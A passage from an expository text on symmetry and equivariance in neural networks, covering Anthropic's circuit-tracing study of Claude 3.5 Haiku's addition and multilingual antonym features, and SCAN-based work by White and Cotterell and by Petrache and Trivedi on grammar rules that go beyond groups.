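It is also unclear whether Claude 3.5 Haiku uses symmetric weights to add two-digit numbers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, describes features that act like entries in a memorised table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed a predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected. The output thus followed a change within the cyclic group of ten last digits, but the experiment does not show whether the weights for different entries are shifted copies of one another. Evidence for symmetric weights is therefore mostly missing in language models, although it is strong in small networks built for the purpose.

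### The opposite of "small" in three languages

The same Anthropic study examined a change that affects a whole sentence. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. If $L$ translates a text into French and $f$ is the model's answer, equivariance means that

$$f(L(x))=L(f(x))$$

Any model that answers correctly in both languages satisfies this equation, even if it has separate circuits for each language. Measuring how much of the computation the languages share is more informative.

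In all three cases, features for "small" and for antonyms led to features for "large", while other features tracked the language and selected the word. The researchers describe this as a combination of language-invariant and language-equivariant circuits. Vision circuits can also combine invariance and equivariance. Olah and colleagues found line detectors in InceptionV1 that respond to a colour contrast across the line for every pair of hues, so the circuit is equivariant to rotation but invariant to hue.

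The researchers then changed one part of the computation at a time. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of each prompt. Replacing the features for size with features for heat produced the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. Replacing the early language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. This is good evidence that the three parts are separable, although the synonym features had to be six times as active as in an ordinary prompt.

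The languages share only part of their circuits. Of 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in the simplified circuit for each prompt. English also has a special role. The shared features for "large" often affect the English word more directly than its translations, and the features for an English quotation mark work partly by suppressing features that would suppress "large". The French circuit is therefore not the English one with the words exchanged, and the weight rule fails between these languages even where the outputs match.

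To test more than a few prompts, the researchers compared which features were active on paragraphs and their translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were much more specific to one language. It was greater than in a smaller model, particularly between languages with different scripts. Anthropic concludes in a summary that shared circuitry increases with scale. In the traced circuit, the step from antonyms to "large" appears to depend on where attention heads attend, which the method could not follow.

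There is good evidence for equivariance in the model's outputs, but inside the model it is approximate. The transformations also do not strictly form a group, because translating a sentence into French and back may produce a different sentence.

### Rules that are not groups

Before anyone had traced these circuits, researchers tried to define language symmetries formally and build them into networks. A common test is SCAN, an artificial task in which a network translates commands into actions, such as "walk and jump twice" into WALK JUMP JUMP. In one version, "jump" appears in training only as a command by itself, and the network is then tested on phrases such as "jump twice".

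*Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment* (White and Cotterell, 2022) uses a group that cycles through the four verbs. One part of its network matches each output word to the input word it comes from. This part receives only word classes, such as "verb" or "direction", so swapping verbs cannot affect it. The other part translates single words and is equivariant by construction. If the whole network handles "walk twice" correctly, it must therefore also handle "jump twice" correctly.

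The guarantee is limited when a command contains two verbs. "Walk after run" has 16 versions, but the group replaces both verbs together and so connects only four of them. In a trained network that White and Cotterell examined, the right answer was nevertheless equally likely for all 16 versions, because the network had learned which words correspond and could treat each verb separately. It scored 100% on the "jump" test and on a similar test with directions. It scored only 28.5% on commands that needed longer outputs than those in training, since exchanging words does not help with length.

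White and Cotterell say a key limitation is that someone has to specify the group in advance. This is feasible for four interchangeable verbs but hard for an open vocabulary, where few words can replace each other in every sentence.

Petrache and Trivedi (2024), in *Generalized grammar rules and structure-based generalization beyond classical equivariance*, argue that groups are too narrow for language in any case. In SCAN, "run and walk" becomes RUN WALK, while "run after walk" becomes WALK RUN. Replacing "and" with "after" therefore reverses the order of the actions. No fixed exchange of output words can do this in general. It would have to turn RUN into WALK here, but into JUMP if the command were "run and jump". Petrache and Trivedi instead write rules for whole phrases:

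$$T(x_1\text{ and }x_2)=T(x_1)\,T(x_2),\qquad T(x_1\text{ after }x_2)=T(x_2)\,T(x_1)$$

Here $T$ translates a command into actions, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ can be any phrases. The rules resemble symmetries because each one covers a large set of inputs, but they need not have inverses. Exchanging verbs is a special case.

Natural languages have many exceptions, so Petrache and Trivedi also define how far a rule is from holding. For every choice of phrases, they count the edits needed to make the two sides of the rule equal, then add up the counts, giving less weight to longer phrases. With one variable and a vocabulary of $V$ words, a phrase of length $\ell$ has weight $V^{-\ell}e^{-\beta\ell}$. The $V^\ell$ phrases of that length have a total weight of $e^{-\beta\ell}$, which for $\beta=1$ is 0.37 at length 1 and 0.007 at length 5. This weighting keeps the sum finite under mild conditions and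 favours learning simple rules first.

The paper proposes a framework but reports no experiments on trained language models. Its measure could detect approximate symmetries that a group-based measure would miss, such as the uneven treatment of English and French. But the proposed measure compares only inputs and outputs, so a model could satisfy every rule with a separate circuit for each phrase. Finding a counterpart to the curve detectors would also require comparing the weights that process "and" with those that process "after".
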